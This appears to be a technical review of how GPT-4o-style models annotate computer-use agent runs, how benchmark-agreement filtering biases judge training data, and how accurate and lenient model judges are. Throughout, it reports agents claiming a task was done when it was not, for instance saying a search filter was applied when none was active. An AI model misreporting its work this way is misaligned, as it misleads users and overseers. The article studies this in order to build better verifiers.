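# Using GPT-4o-style models to annotate agent trajectories, and the bias from keeping only annotations that match benchmark ground truth

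## Trajectories, annotator models and the agreement filter

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate ordinary software. Given a task in plain language and pictures of the screen, they click, type and scroll until they signal that the task is finished. Anyone who trains or tests such agents needs to know which runs succeeded. Developers often have a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, read the record of a run and write down whether the agent did what the user asked. They then use these assessments to train smaller, cheaper models to assess runs. If the runs come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with its own scoring procedure, developers can also discard the assessments that disagree with the benchmark's score. This filtering can remove wrong assessments, but it also changes which runs the smaller model learns from, and few studies have measured that effect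 directly.

### The record of a run

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to make DuckDuckGo the default search engine in Chrome. The agent opens the browser's menu, goes to the settings page and clicks "Search engine", which opens a window with a list of engines. The agent clicks DuckDuckGo, a dot appears beside the name, and the agent ends the run by reporting that DuckDuckGo is now the default. But it never clicked the button that confirms the choice, so Chrome still uses Google.

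The *trajectory* is the record of this run: the task instruction, then the screens, actions and stated reasoning, step by step. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, define the part after the instruction as a sequence, which in compact form is

$$\mathcal{T} = \big[\,(o_i, r_i, a_i)_{i=1}^{n-1},\; o_n\,\big]$$

where $o_i$ is the state of the browser at step $i$, $a_i$ is the agent's action and $r_i$ is the reasoning the agent gave for it. In the example, $o_n$ is the screen with the dot beside DuckDuckGo.

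A *checker* is the benchmark's own evaluation procedure, usually a script that inspects the final state of the machine. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkers for its benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. After a run, a "getter" function retrieves the relevant item from the machine, and an evaluator function tests it. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator tests whether Amazon's are gone. For the search-engine task, a getter would fetch Chrome's settings file, the evaluator would find Google there, and the run would score zero.

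The *benchmark label* is the success or failure that the checker assigns. But OSWorld's score can be a fraction when the agent completes part of a task, so a developer who wants a binary label has to pick a cut-off. Also, 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the agent earns the point on those by declaring them impossible.

An *annotator model* is the strong model, such as GPT-4o, that labels trajectories for use as training data. It cannot read the settings file, so it has to work from screenshots and text. Developers decide how much of the record it receives. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mostly supplied only the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot, because earlier screenshots did not help in preliminary tests. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that assess trajectories,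 supplies the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. Its prompt warns that the action history may wrongly claim success. It also tells the model to mark a run as failed if the agent answered from memory or guessed, even if the answer is correct, and not to penalize detours if the final result is correct.

The annotator returns a *verdict*, which states whether the run succeeded or failed, and a *rationale*, the written reasoning that accompanies it. In the example, the annotator receives a screenshot with the dot beside DuckDuckGo and the agent's confident closing message. The only evidence that the run failed is an unclicked button in a window that should have closed. This run is a *false success*, a failed run that the agent reports as completed.

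### Why labels run short

Besides ranking agents on leaderboards, developers want a label on every run so they can measure an agent's success rate on new tasks and select successful runs for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and reward, the label is the reward. This use requires the most labels because each attempt during training needs its own.

Scripts cannot judge every trajectory. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks. A graduate student took about two hours to write and examine the evaluation for a single task, and some applications required reverse engineering, for instance to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird. The whole benchmark took nine students about 1,800 hours. Each script also works only for its own task and has to inspect the machine's final state, which is no longer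 available for an archive of old trajectories. Scripts can also reject valid solutions their designers did not foresee.

People are slower still. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on human labels for the 1,019 trajectories in *OSReward*, or about 47 minutes per trajectory. Much of that time went to having three people label each trajectory independently and senior reviewers settle disagreements. The same paper describes a modest reinforcement learning run as 200 updates with 16 tasks each and 16 attempts per task, which requires 51,200 verdicts. At 47 minutes each, those would take about 40,000 hours. A single annotator working quickly might cut that to a third or less, but this would still be far too slow.

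A strong vision-language model can label that many runs, but it is expensive. *OSReward* estimates that those 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, compared with about $68 with a small open model that the same team trained for the purpose. Because a research project needs many such rounds of labeling, developers train a smaller model, called a *judge model*, on the annotator's output and later use it to score or reward agents.

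### Why annotate a run that already has a label

If the training runs come from a benchmark with checkers, their labels already exist, so for some purposes a strong model doesn't need to label them again. For example, a developer who wanted only a classifier, a model that takes in a trajectory and outputs a number, could train it on the benchmark labels.

A label is a single bit that records only whether a run succeeded. The search-engine run gets a zero, and so does a run in which the agent failed to open Chrome. An annotation of the search-engine run can state that the agent chose the right engine, made its mistake at the last step, and could have fixed it by clicking the confirmation button. A judge model trained on such annotations can learn to go through the screens, compare them with the instruction, identify the first error, and then decide whether the run succeeded. Locating the error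 also matters for reinforcement learning, because a reward system can then penalise the faulty step without penalising the good ones before it.

Developers want the judge model for tasks that have no checker, where it will have only screenshots and text to go on. They train it on benchmark runs, where a script has already established the answer by other means, so that it learns to reach a verdict from screenshots and text. They hope this skill carries over to software for which nobody has written scripts.

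The checker gives a verdict that developers treat as true, but it gives no explanation. The annotator complements it by providing an explanation, though the annotator's own verdict may be wrong.

### The filter and its four cases

The *agreement filter* keeps an annotation only if its verdict equals the benchmark label. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to obtain a training set of 860 trajectories with GPT-4o annotations. The verdict and the label each have two possible values, so there are four cases.

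| Annotator's verdict | Benchmark label | In the search-engine example | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The agent confirmed its choice, and the annotator recognised the change | Keeps |
| Failure | Failure | The agent skipped the confirmation, and the annotator spotted the omission | Keeps |
| Success | Failure | The agent skipped the confirmation, and the annotator went by the closing message | Discards |
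| Failure | Success | The agent confirmed its choice, but the annotator found no proof of it on the last screens | Discards |

Both kinds of mistake in the discarded rows occur in practice. Sun and colleagues sorted the errors of the models they tested for *OSReward* into categories that included accepting an unfinished task, typically because the agent claimed completion, and rejecting a finished one because the final screen did not visibly confirm it.

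The filter keeps failed runs as well as successful ones. A judge model needs both because it has to learn to recognize failure. In a more familiar practice, developers keep only successful runs and train an *agent* on them. The filter removes annotations that appear to be mistaken, along with their trajectories unless the developer requests a second annotation. The *OSReward* paper also uses the phrase "agreement filter", but for a rule that keeps a trajectory when several models agree with *one another*, without using a benchmark label.

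The *retention rate* is the share of annotations that pass the filter, overall or within a group. If 800 of 1,000 annotations pass, it is 80%. *Success recall* is the share of truly successful runs that receive the right verdict, and *failure recall* is the same share for truly failed runs. As long as the benchmark labels are correct, success recall equals the retention rate among successful runs, and failure recall equals the retention rate among failed runs. An annotator with low failure recall shows *leniency*, a tendency to call failed runs successful. The filter then removes a larger share of the failed runs than of the successful ones.

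Verdicts also vary from one attempt to the next. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change when the same model judges the same run again, with either the same settings or slightly different ones, such as a different number of screenshots. A run with an unstable verdict may pass the filter on one attempt and fail it on another.

### Where the method came from

The filter is a form of rejection sampling, which for language models means generating many answers, testing each one, and keeping only those that pass. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning in *STaR*. They had many questions with known answers but almost no worked explanations, a problem similar to the one judge developers face. They showed a language model a few worked examples, had it write a rationale and an answer for each question, kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer,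 and fine-tuned the model on those. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) states the rule formally. For a question $x$ with known answer $y$, the model generates a rationale $\hat{r}$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, and the triple $(x, \hat{r}, y)$ enters the training set only if $\hat{y} = y$. The agreement filter applies the same rule, with a trajectory as the question, a verdict as the generated answer, and a benchmark label as the known answer.

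The method assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state explicitly, that a rationale ending in the right answer is better than one ending in a wrong answer. This seems reasonable on average, and it worked for them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, their model came within half a percentage point of one 30 times its size. But they also found that a model trained only on questions it already answers correctly learns nothing from the rest, so its progress stalls. To fix this, they revealed the correct answer to the failed questions, had the model write a rationale that led to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. The agreement filter alone does not include this step.

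The other precursor is the model-based evaluator for agents. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a general vision-language model could replace hand-written checkers on web and phone tasks, and that its verdicts could improve agents. In one experiment, the evaluator's verdicts determined when a web agent reflected on a failed attempt and tried again. In another, on iPhone tasks that had no benchmark environment, they collected 737 runs, kept only the steps the evaluator had rated as helpful, and fine-tuned the agent on those. The agent's successes rose from 8 to 14 on 52 test tasks, compared with 11 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered runs.

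These experiments used the evaluator's verdicts and discarded its explanations, so a poor explanation beside a correct verdict did not affect Pan and colleagues' results. The paper's closing section suggests that later work might use the explanations, as training a judge model does. The quality of the explanations then matters more, because the judge is trained to imitate any poor ones in its training set.

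GPT-4o, the annotator in the best-documented case, is a 2024 model that stronger ones have since replaced. It ranked 22nd of 27 models by accuracy in the *OSReward* comparison, and Sun and colleagues used a group of strong models instead of a single annotator for their own training corpus of nearly 100,000 annotated judgments. The filter works the same way with any annotator, because it only compares a verdict with a label. A better annotator puts fewer runs into the two discarded rows of the table, but the runs that remain there will tend to be ones that even a strong model misreads.

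## How the pipelines work, from rollout to training set

The *SEAgent* system teaches a computer-use agent to operate unfamiliar software without human labels. The agent attempts tasks, a judge model assesses each run, and the agent learns from these assessments, which are its only source of reward. A third model generates harder tasks for the next round. Sun and colleagues wanted the system to run on open models and considered constant calls to GPT-4o inefficient, so they used GPT-4o to write a training set for a small judge of their own.

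### How SEAgent's 860 annotations came about

Sun and colleagues began with 43 feasible Chrome tasks from OSWorld. UI-TARS, an open model built for operating computers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the tasks, and the team saved each run as a sequence of screenshots. They gave GPT-4o the task instruction and the full sequence, because the final screen alone can hide an earlier mistake. For instance, a message that a flight is booked does not show whether the agent picked the right date.

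The prompt has no slot for the agent's actions or stated reasoning, although the paper's main text describes the judge's input as states and actions. With this prompt, GPT-4o would see the dot beside DuckDuckGo in the search-engine example but not the agent's closing claim, and it would have to infer the clicks from changes between screenshots.

GPT-4o first writes out its reasoning and then fills in six fields. Suppose the search-engine run has five steps: the agent opens the menu, opens the settings, opens the list of engines, clicks DuckDuckGo and ends the run. A good annotation would look like this:

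| Field | Content | Search-engine example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the agent fully completed the task | False |
| Redundant | Steps that did not help | None |
| Optimized | Whether the agent took an efficient route | Arguable: no step is wasted, but one is missing |
| First Error Step | Where the first mistake occurred | 5 |
| Error Type | A brief description of the mistake | Ended the run without confirming the choice |
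| Correct Action | What the agent should have done instead | Click the confirmation button |

The training data also include a short caption for each screenshot, which the printed prompt does not request.

Under the prompt, GPT-4o must answer False unless the agent finished the whole task, and must count a missing confirmation screen as an error. This wording should help with runs like the example, but it could also lead GPT-4o to reject a successful run in a program that never displays a confirmation.

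The agreement filter then left 860 annotated trajectories. OSWorld supplies only a score for each run, so the filter could check only the Correctness field. The other five fields, the reasoning, and the captions entered the training set as GPT-4o wrote them.

A further 1,000 examples never went through the filter. Each pairs screenshots from before and after a single action with GPT-4o's description of what changed. OSWorld has no label for such a description. Sun and colleagues added these examples so that the judge would learn to notice small changes. They combined the two sets without reweighting, so about 54% of the training examples were never checked against a label. These examples make up a smaller share of the training images, because a full trajectory contains many more than two.

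The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, for 2,000 iterations on eight A100 GPUs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained the judge to produce the whole annotation, including the captions and the reasoning. It received the same prompt as GPT-4o, both in training and later when it supplied rewards. Sun and colleagues call the result the World State Model. They trained it only on runs in Chrome but used it to judge runs in five other programs: VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, and LibreOffice's Writer and Impress.

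### From a judgment to a reward

The agent's practice tasks in those programs come from a language model and have no checker. The judge's fields alone determine which actions the agent should learn to repeat, according to three rules:

- If Correctness is True and no step is redundant, every action counts as correct.
- If Correctness is True but redundant steps begin at step $k$, only the actions before $k$ count as correct.
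- If Correctness is False and the first error is at step $e$, the actions before $e$ count as correct, the action at $e$ counts as a failure, and later actions receive no label.

In the search-engine example, the first four actions would count as correct, and ending the run would count as a failure. If the judge had accepted the run, all five actions would count as correct, including the premature ending. If it had rejected the run but placed the error at step 3, training would penalize the agent for opening the right window, even though the judge was right to reject the run.

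Each approved action becomes a reference answer, $a_T$. During training, the agent proposes eight actions for the same situation, and each proposal $a$ earns the reward

$$r(a, a_T) = \mathbb{I}\big[\text{type}(a) = \text{type}(a_T)\big] + r_{\text{dist}}(a, a_T)$$

The first term is 1 if the proposal is the same type of action as the reference, such as a click, and 0 otherwise. The second term, between 0 and 1, measures how close the two actions are, based on the distance between the two positions for clicks and the overlap between the two strings for typed text. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then compares each reward with the average of the eight and makes the better proposals more likely. For failure actions, Sun and colleagues add a separate loss term, with a weight of 0.2, that discourages the agent from repeating them.

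Sun and colleagues call $a_T$ the ground-truth action, but it is only an action that the agent took and the judge approved. A mistake that the judge learned from GPT-4o can therefore reach the agent as a correct answer. This could happen in many runs. The paper counts 4,245 runs over the agent's training in the five programs, and 3,123 of them (74%) were recorded as successes with no script to confirm them.

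*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains models to assess single actions, lists SEAgent's data as 4,245 samples in a table of datasets for such models. This equals the total number of runs above, so the figure appears to be the number of runs that the finished judge labeled for the agent, not the 860 annotations that trained the judge.

### What the paper leaves out

Anyone who wanted to measure the effect of SEAgent's filter would need four facts that Sun and colleagues do not give in the second preprint version of their paper. The README of Sun and colleagues' code repository does not supply them either. It lists training and inference scripts and the weights of both models, but no annotation data. The missing facts are:

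- *How many runs GPT-4o annotated.* The overall retention rate is 860 divided by this number. The filter could have removed 50 annotations or 2,000, and the published account would be the same.
- *How many successful and how many failed runs passed.* In the five other programs, the smaller version of UI-TARS succeeded on 11.3% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21.7%. If they did about as well in Chrome and contributed equally many runs, roughly five out of six raw runs were failures. A lenient annotator would then have cost the training set a large number of them.
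- *The class balance of the 860 annotations.* The judge may have learned mostly from failures, mostly from successes or from an even mix.
- *How a judge performs without the filter.* Sun and colleagues trained the judge with and without the 1,000 screenshot descriptions, but they report no version trained on everything GPT-4o wrote.

The last of these would have been cheap to find out, since the discarded annotations already existed and the fine-tuning run is small.

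Sun and colleagues also do not state how many runs each task received, whether GPT-4o had one attempt per run or several, or how they treated OSWorld's fractional scores. The 860 annotations average 20 per task, so the judge was trained on at most 43 different instructions. The number is possibly fewer, because the filter would have removed any task for which GPT-4o misjudged every run.

### Matching a known answer

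Other teams also have a strong model write judgments, then use a rule to discard some of them. The teams differ mainly in what a judgment must match to be kept.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to pick the better of two chatbot responses. They had no human preferences to use as labels, so they built pairs in which they already knew which response should win. From a large collection of user requests, they selected 20,582 that call for reasoning. For each, the language model Mixtral wrote a response, then wrote a similar but different request and answered that one. If the original request is for a train's average speed, for example, the altered one might be for the distance it covered. A good answer to the altered request is a poor answer to the original, so the judge should prefer the first response. They randomized the order of the two responses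 so that the judge could not learn to prefer a position.

Their filter differs from SEAgent's in that a model gets 15 attempts at each pair. Wang and colleagues remove every judgment that picks the wrong response, keep one of the remaining judgments at random, and drop the pair only if all 15 were wrong. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a pair stays in the training set is

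$$1 - (1 - p)^{15}$$

If the model judges a hard pair correctly only 10% of the time, the pair has a 79% chance of being kept after 15 attempts, compared with 10% after one. Repeated sampling therefore keeps many difficult examples that a single attempt would lose. But a model that guesses at random between the two verdicts ($p = 0.5$) has a 99.997% chance of keeping any given pair, so nearly every pair can yield a correct verdict even when the reasoning behind it is poor. The same would apply to success-or-failure verdicts on trajectories.

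Wang and colleagues repeat the process over several rounds. Mixtral writes the judgments for the first round, and the newly trained judge writes them for each later one. Each round's fine-tuning starts again from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, because a better judge finds a correct verdict for more pairs. They also sample equal numbers of examples where the first response is better and where the second is. The description of SEAgent does not mention a similar balancing step.

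The known answer can also come from human preferences or from mathematics problems, where a response wins if its final answer is correct. The same team tried both in side experiments. The mathematics version is the closest to an agent benchmark, because an external check of the result decides which response is right.

### Giving the annotator the error

The model in *OS-Oracle* assesses a single proposed action before the agent carries it out. To train it, Wu and colleagues needed many examples of wrong actions, but most public datasets consist of expert demonstrations, in which nearly every action is right. Labeling the steps of failed runs was not an easy way out, because it is hard to tell which step caused a failure. They therefore took correct steps from seven existing datasets and damaged them in four ways:

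- They inserted typing before the click that activates a text field, repeated a click that had already worked, or scrolled where the page could move no further.
- They placed the agent on an unexpected screen, taken from a similar run, and treated every action except going back as wrong.
- They ended a task too early or added steps after its completion.
- They moved a click to a different element on the same screen.

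This gave them the label and the cause of each error in advance. For each wrong action, GPT-4o received the task history, the action and an explanation of the error, and wrote a rationale. Wu and colleagues still discarded samples in which GPT-4o's judgment conflicted with the label, but they do not report how many. They describe providing an explanation only for wrong actions, so GPT-4o may have had to judge the correct ones unaided. In that case, the filter would have removed mainly correct actions that GPT-4o misjudged. The final set contains 162,760 correct and 150,667 wrong actions, but the team could choose how many of each to generate, so these counts don't show what the filter removed.

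The labels depend on assumptions about what counts as a mistake. An agent on an unexpected screen can sometimes recover without going back, and two different links may lead to the same page. Wu and colleagues had human experts label each of the 738 actions in their test set because a task often allows several valid next steps. They describe no such review for the training set. An annotation that conflicts with a training label may therefore sometimes be correct, and the filter then deletes it.

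### Matching other models

Most recorded runs have no known answer. *OSReward*, by Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *SEAgent*), labels runs from the web, phones and three desktop systems, some of them from public collections. To build the training corpus, OS-Shepherd-100K, the team collected 321,631 verdicts from strong models. They varied the model and the screenshots it received, for example the last five or the first and the last two. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest models dissented. About 85% of the runs passed.

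The team chose this rule over a majority vote after finding that strong models tend to fail on the same runs, so extra votes add little. A majority vote also forces a label onto disputed runs, which can be left out of a training set. But requiring unanimity cannot expose a mistake that all the models share. Suppose every model accepts the search-engine run because of the dot beside DuckDuckGo. OSWorld's checker would find Google in the settings file, and SEAgent's filter would discard the annotation, but the consensus rule would keep the run and label it a success. The rule also discards runs that the models disagree about, even when the settings file shows a clear outcome.

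Each label in the corpus comes from the whole group of models, but the rationale comes from one model, by default Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini did not assess the run or disagreed with the group, the team used the rationale of another model that agreed. They had tried mixing rationales from different models more freely, but the varied styles made early training unstable. The small judge therefore mostly learns to reason like Gemini, on runs where Gemini agreed with the group.

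After filtering, about 70,000 runs remained. Each could appear twice, once with only a verdict and once with added ratings of the agent's efficiency and how closely it followed the user's intent. This produced 96,600 training samples, 58.7% of them successes. The team reports balancing the mix, so these numbers also cannot show whether the filter removed more failures than successes.

Sun and colleagues then assembled about 3,100 runs for a short round of reinforcement learning. These were runs that the partly trained judge got wrong with its most likely answer but right in some of its random samples, plus some ordinary successes added for balance. Most of the 3,100 were false successes. The reward was 1.0 for a verdict that matched the consensus label, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer. The rationale did not affect the reward. This stage gives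 hard runs more weight, but only those on which the strong models had already agreed.

### Accepting a single model's verdict

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) filters runs by GPT-4o's judgment alone, without checking it against a known answer or a second opinion. The team mainly wanted to train an agent rather than a judge. They had OpenAI's computer-use model attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each, which produced about 21,000 runs on live websites. GPT-4o read the actions and screenshots of each run and decided whether it had succeeded. The team kept the 13,338 runs that GPT-4o accepted, or about 63%, and discarded the rest. The remaining data therefore includes the runs that GPT-4o accepted by mistake, which an agreement filter would have removed.

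He and colleagues then filtered individual steps. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, received the recent screenshots and an enlarged view of the spot where the agent acted. It described the screen, assessed the action, considered three alternatives and gave the action a score from 0 to 10. An action lost points if an alternative was clearly better, for example, when the agent scrolled although the answer was already in view. The agent learned only from steps that scored above 5, which reduced the training data from 97,000 steps to 46,000. The low-scoring steps stayed in the record as context, so the agent could still learn how to continue after a mistake.

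By this standard, more than half the steps in the accepted runs were wrong or wasteful. The standard is demanding and o4-mini's scores are unverified, but the result shows that a run's success is weak evidence that its steps were good. This matters for SEAgent, whose judge must also find redundant steps and errors, because OSWorld's label records only whether a run succeeded, not whether it contained detours.

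He et al. also used the step scores to train a judge, the 7-billion-parameter model StepRM, to reproduce o4-mini's output. They give the size of the training set as 50,000 steps in one place and 200,000 in another. Each step's label and reasoning came from o4-mini, with no outside answer to check them against. SEAgent has only 860 annotations, but a script confirmed the verdict in each one.

The table compares the pipelines. *WebSTAR* has two rows because its two filters work on different units.

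| Pipeline | Source of the label | Source of the rationale | What the team discards | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEAgent* (Sun and colleagues) | OSWorld's checker | GPT-4o | Annotations whose verdict differs from the label | Not reported; 860 remain |
| *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues) | The way the team built each pair | Mixtral, later the judge itself | Wrong judgments, and pairs with no right judgment in 15 attempts | Varies by round |
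| *OS-Oracle* (Wu and colleagues) | Demonstrations and deliberately damaged steps | GPT-4o, with the error supplied for wrong actions | Samples on which GPT-4o conflicts with the label | Not reported; 313,427 remain |
| OS-Shepherd-100K (Sun and colleagues) | Near-unanimous verdicts of strong models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, or another model that agrees with the label | Runs on which the models disagree | About 85% of runs |
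| *WebSTAR*, whole runs (He and colleagues) | GPT-4o's verdict | Not used | Runs that GPT-4o judges to have failed | About 63% of runs |
| *WebSTAR*, single steps (He and colleagues) | o4-mini's score | o4-mini, for the StepRM judge | Steps that score 5 or less, when training the agent | About 47% of steps |

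## How accurate and repeatable model verdicts are

The annotator's errors determine which runs the agreement filter removes. Several teams have measured such errors by comparing model verdicts with human labels. They call any model that returns a verdict a "judge", including strong models such as GPT-4o that developers use as annotators.

### Scoring a judge

In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 1,019 runs that people had already labeled. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and may be off by one or two.

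| | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 426 | 14 | 440 |
| Run failed | 180 | 399 | 579 |
| Total | 606 | 413 | 1,019 |

*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 81.0% (825 of 1,019). *Success recall*, the share of successful runs that the model accepted, is 96.8% (426 of 440), and *failure recall*, the share of failed runs that it rejected, is about 69.0%. *Precision*, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, is 70% (426 of 606). Precision matters most to someone who trains an agent on accepted runs, because the other 30% are failed runs that the agent would learn to imitate.

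*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two recalls, here 82.9%. A judge that gives every run the same verdict scores 50% on it, whatever the mix of runs. *Cohen's kappa* also corrects for easy agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge and the human labels agree on a share $p_o$ of the runs, and they would agree on a share $p_e$ if the judge handed out the same number of acceptances at random. GPT-4o accepted 59.5% of the runs, and 43.2% had succeeded, so $p_e = 0.595 \times 0.432 + 0.405 \times 0.568 = 0.487$. With $p_o = 0.810$, kappa comes to 0.63. A perfect judge would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.

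Accuracy is misleading when most runs fail. Suppose a judge with GPT-4o's two recalls evaluates 1,000 runs, of which 100 succeeded. It accepts 97 of the successes and 279 of the failures, so its accuracy is 72% and its precision is 26%. A judge that rejected every run would have 90% accuracy but never find a success. Precision can mislead too, since it is 26% here instead of 70% only because successes are rarer. The two recalls don't depend directly on the success rate, but they do depend on how difficult the runs are.

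### Leniency

Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges with the same prompt, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. They mention about 90% as a common working requirement for a model that supplies training rewards. The table shows results for five of the judges on all 1,019 runs and on a subset of 284 hard ones.

| Judge | Accuracy, all | Success recall, all | Failure recall, all | Accuracy, hard | Success recall, hard | Failure recall, hard |
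|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Most of the 27 judges are lenient, especially GPT-4o, which accepted about 13 failed runs for every successful run it rejected. The ratio was three to one across all judges and about two to one for the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that had stopped short of the goal.

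GPT-5.2's recalls imply that it rejected about 119 successes and accepted only 45 failures. This contradicts the paper's description of accepting failures as the leading error of every judge. Leniency is therefore common but not universal, and a developer who switches annotators may get errors in the opposite direction.

The hard runs are mostly cases that human annotators had disagreed on. Senior reviewers re-examined each one, and about 70% are failures. Many of the failures look like completed tasks in the record. GPT-4o caught only 34 of the 198 hard failures, and its balanced accuracy of 53.9% is close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy of 69.7% equals that of a judge that rejects every run, but its balanced accuracy is far above the 50% such a judge would get.

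Subtracting the hard runs from the full set shows that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8 were each right on about 97% of the other 735. Nearly the whole gap between GPT-4o and the best judge comes from the hard runs, which account for 172 of GPT-4o's 194 errors. An accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on how many hard runs the test set contains. Human readers struggle with them too. When three annotators first labeled the runs independently, they agreed unanimously on only 75%.

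### Reliance on the agent's own account

To find out what verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues reran twelve of the judges with parts of the record removed. Without the text of the agent's actions and reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. The drop was several times as large on web tasks, where the text records what the agent typed. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point.

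They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on what the screen shows, so judges can accept a failed run if its closing message is confident. The hard runs offer some support for this, since judges caught planning errors, which are visible in the text, more often than errors that require a close look at the screen.

But the experiment does not fully establish the cause. The text helped the judges overall. A direct test would measure whether they caught more false successes without the agent's reasoning, and the averages do not show this.

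Lù and colleagues describe two mistakes by GPT-4o judges that make the explanation more convincing. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run, although no filter was active. In another run, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

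The judge sometimes errs even when the agent has claimed nothing false. In one case, a user asked for the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and said it had found it, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

### Other runs, other designs

In 2025, the main evidence came from *AgentRewardBench*, in which Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on web runs. The most precise was a GPT-4o judge, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall of successful runs. It received the agent's actions and reasoning, along with the final page's accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the page. Its precision was 94.6% on basic office workflows but 63.0% on tasks that require visual reasoning.

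The 70% limit sounds worse than it is, because few of these runs succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) divides the same 1,302 runs by outcome, and its counts add up to 356 successes, or 27%. With that mix, the GPT-4o judge's precision and recall imply that it rejected about 86% of the failures. On OSReward, its precision was almost the same, but it rejected only 69% of the failures.

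Rosset and colleagues also built a benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, from 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their staff labeled 140 of the runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labeled the other 106. The WebVoyager benchmark's evaluator, which uses GPT-4o, passed 45% of the failed runs in the first group and 60% in the second. The team's own verifier, which uses GPT-5.2, passed 1% and 8%.

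The new verifier first writes success criteria from the task alone, so that it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the criteria once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots. A mismatch can expose a claim that nothing on the screen supports, and the screenshots take precedence over the agent's claims. Verifying one typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

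The comparison changes both the design and the model. Other tests in the paper make it possible to separate them on the 140 runs:

| Design and model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| New verifier, GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| New verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

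Rosset and colleagues credit the design, and the kappa column supports them, since GPT-4o in the new design agrees with people more than GPT-5.2 does in the old one. But replacing the model reduced leniency more. It lowered the share of accepted failures from 45% to 10%, while replacing the design lowered it only to 36%. A developer who adopted the new design but kept GPT-4o as the annotator would still accept over a third of the failed runs. GPT-5.2 makes this error less often partly because it is stricter, and it also rejects more successes, both here and on OSReward.

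The lowest figures deserve some caution. The team refined its verifier over 32 experiments against the labels of the 140 runs, so the 1% figure may not hold for new runs. The 8% figure is based on labels from annotators who had already seen the verifier's verdict. The verifier accepted 5% of the failures but rejected 62% of the successes when judged against the labels the same annotators gave before seeing its verdict.

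Annotators reversed 34 judgments after seeing the model's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have deferred to the model, but their original judgments may also have been too lenient. One annotator described at first giving too much credit to work that looked mostly correct, for instance when an agent found the requested list but never returned it to the user.

A verifier can also search the record of a run. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a model choose which frames to open, enlarge parts of them and look for evidence for and against success. With Gemini 3 Flash, this method scored 70.4% on OSReward's hard runs, compared with 57.4% for a single call to the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 73.1%, with a balanced accuracy of 69.2%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in one call. The hard runs therefore remain difficult even for a verifier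 that can search for evidence.

### Verdicts that change on a second attempt

A judge's average accuracy does not measure how repeatable its verdicts are. Sun and colleagues had models judge the same runs again at temperature 0.7, where word choice is partly random. They also turned the randomness off and compared verdicts before and after changing the input.

| Change | Flip rate | Effect on accuracy |
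|---|---|---|
| Same input, judged again at temperature 0.7 | 6–9% | Little |
| Different selection of screenshots, or no marker showing where the agent clicked | 5–7% | Less than half a point for the selection |
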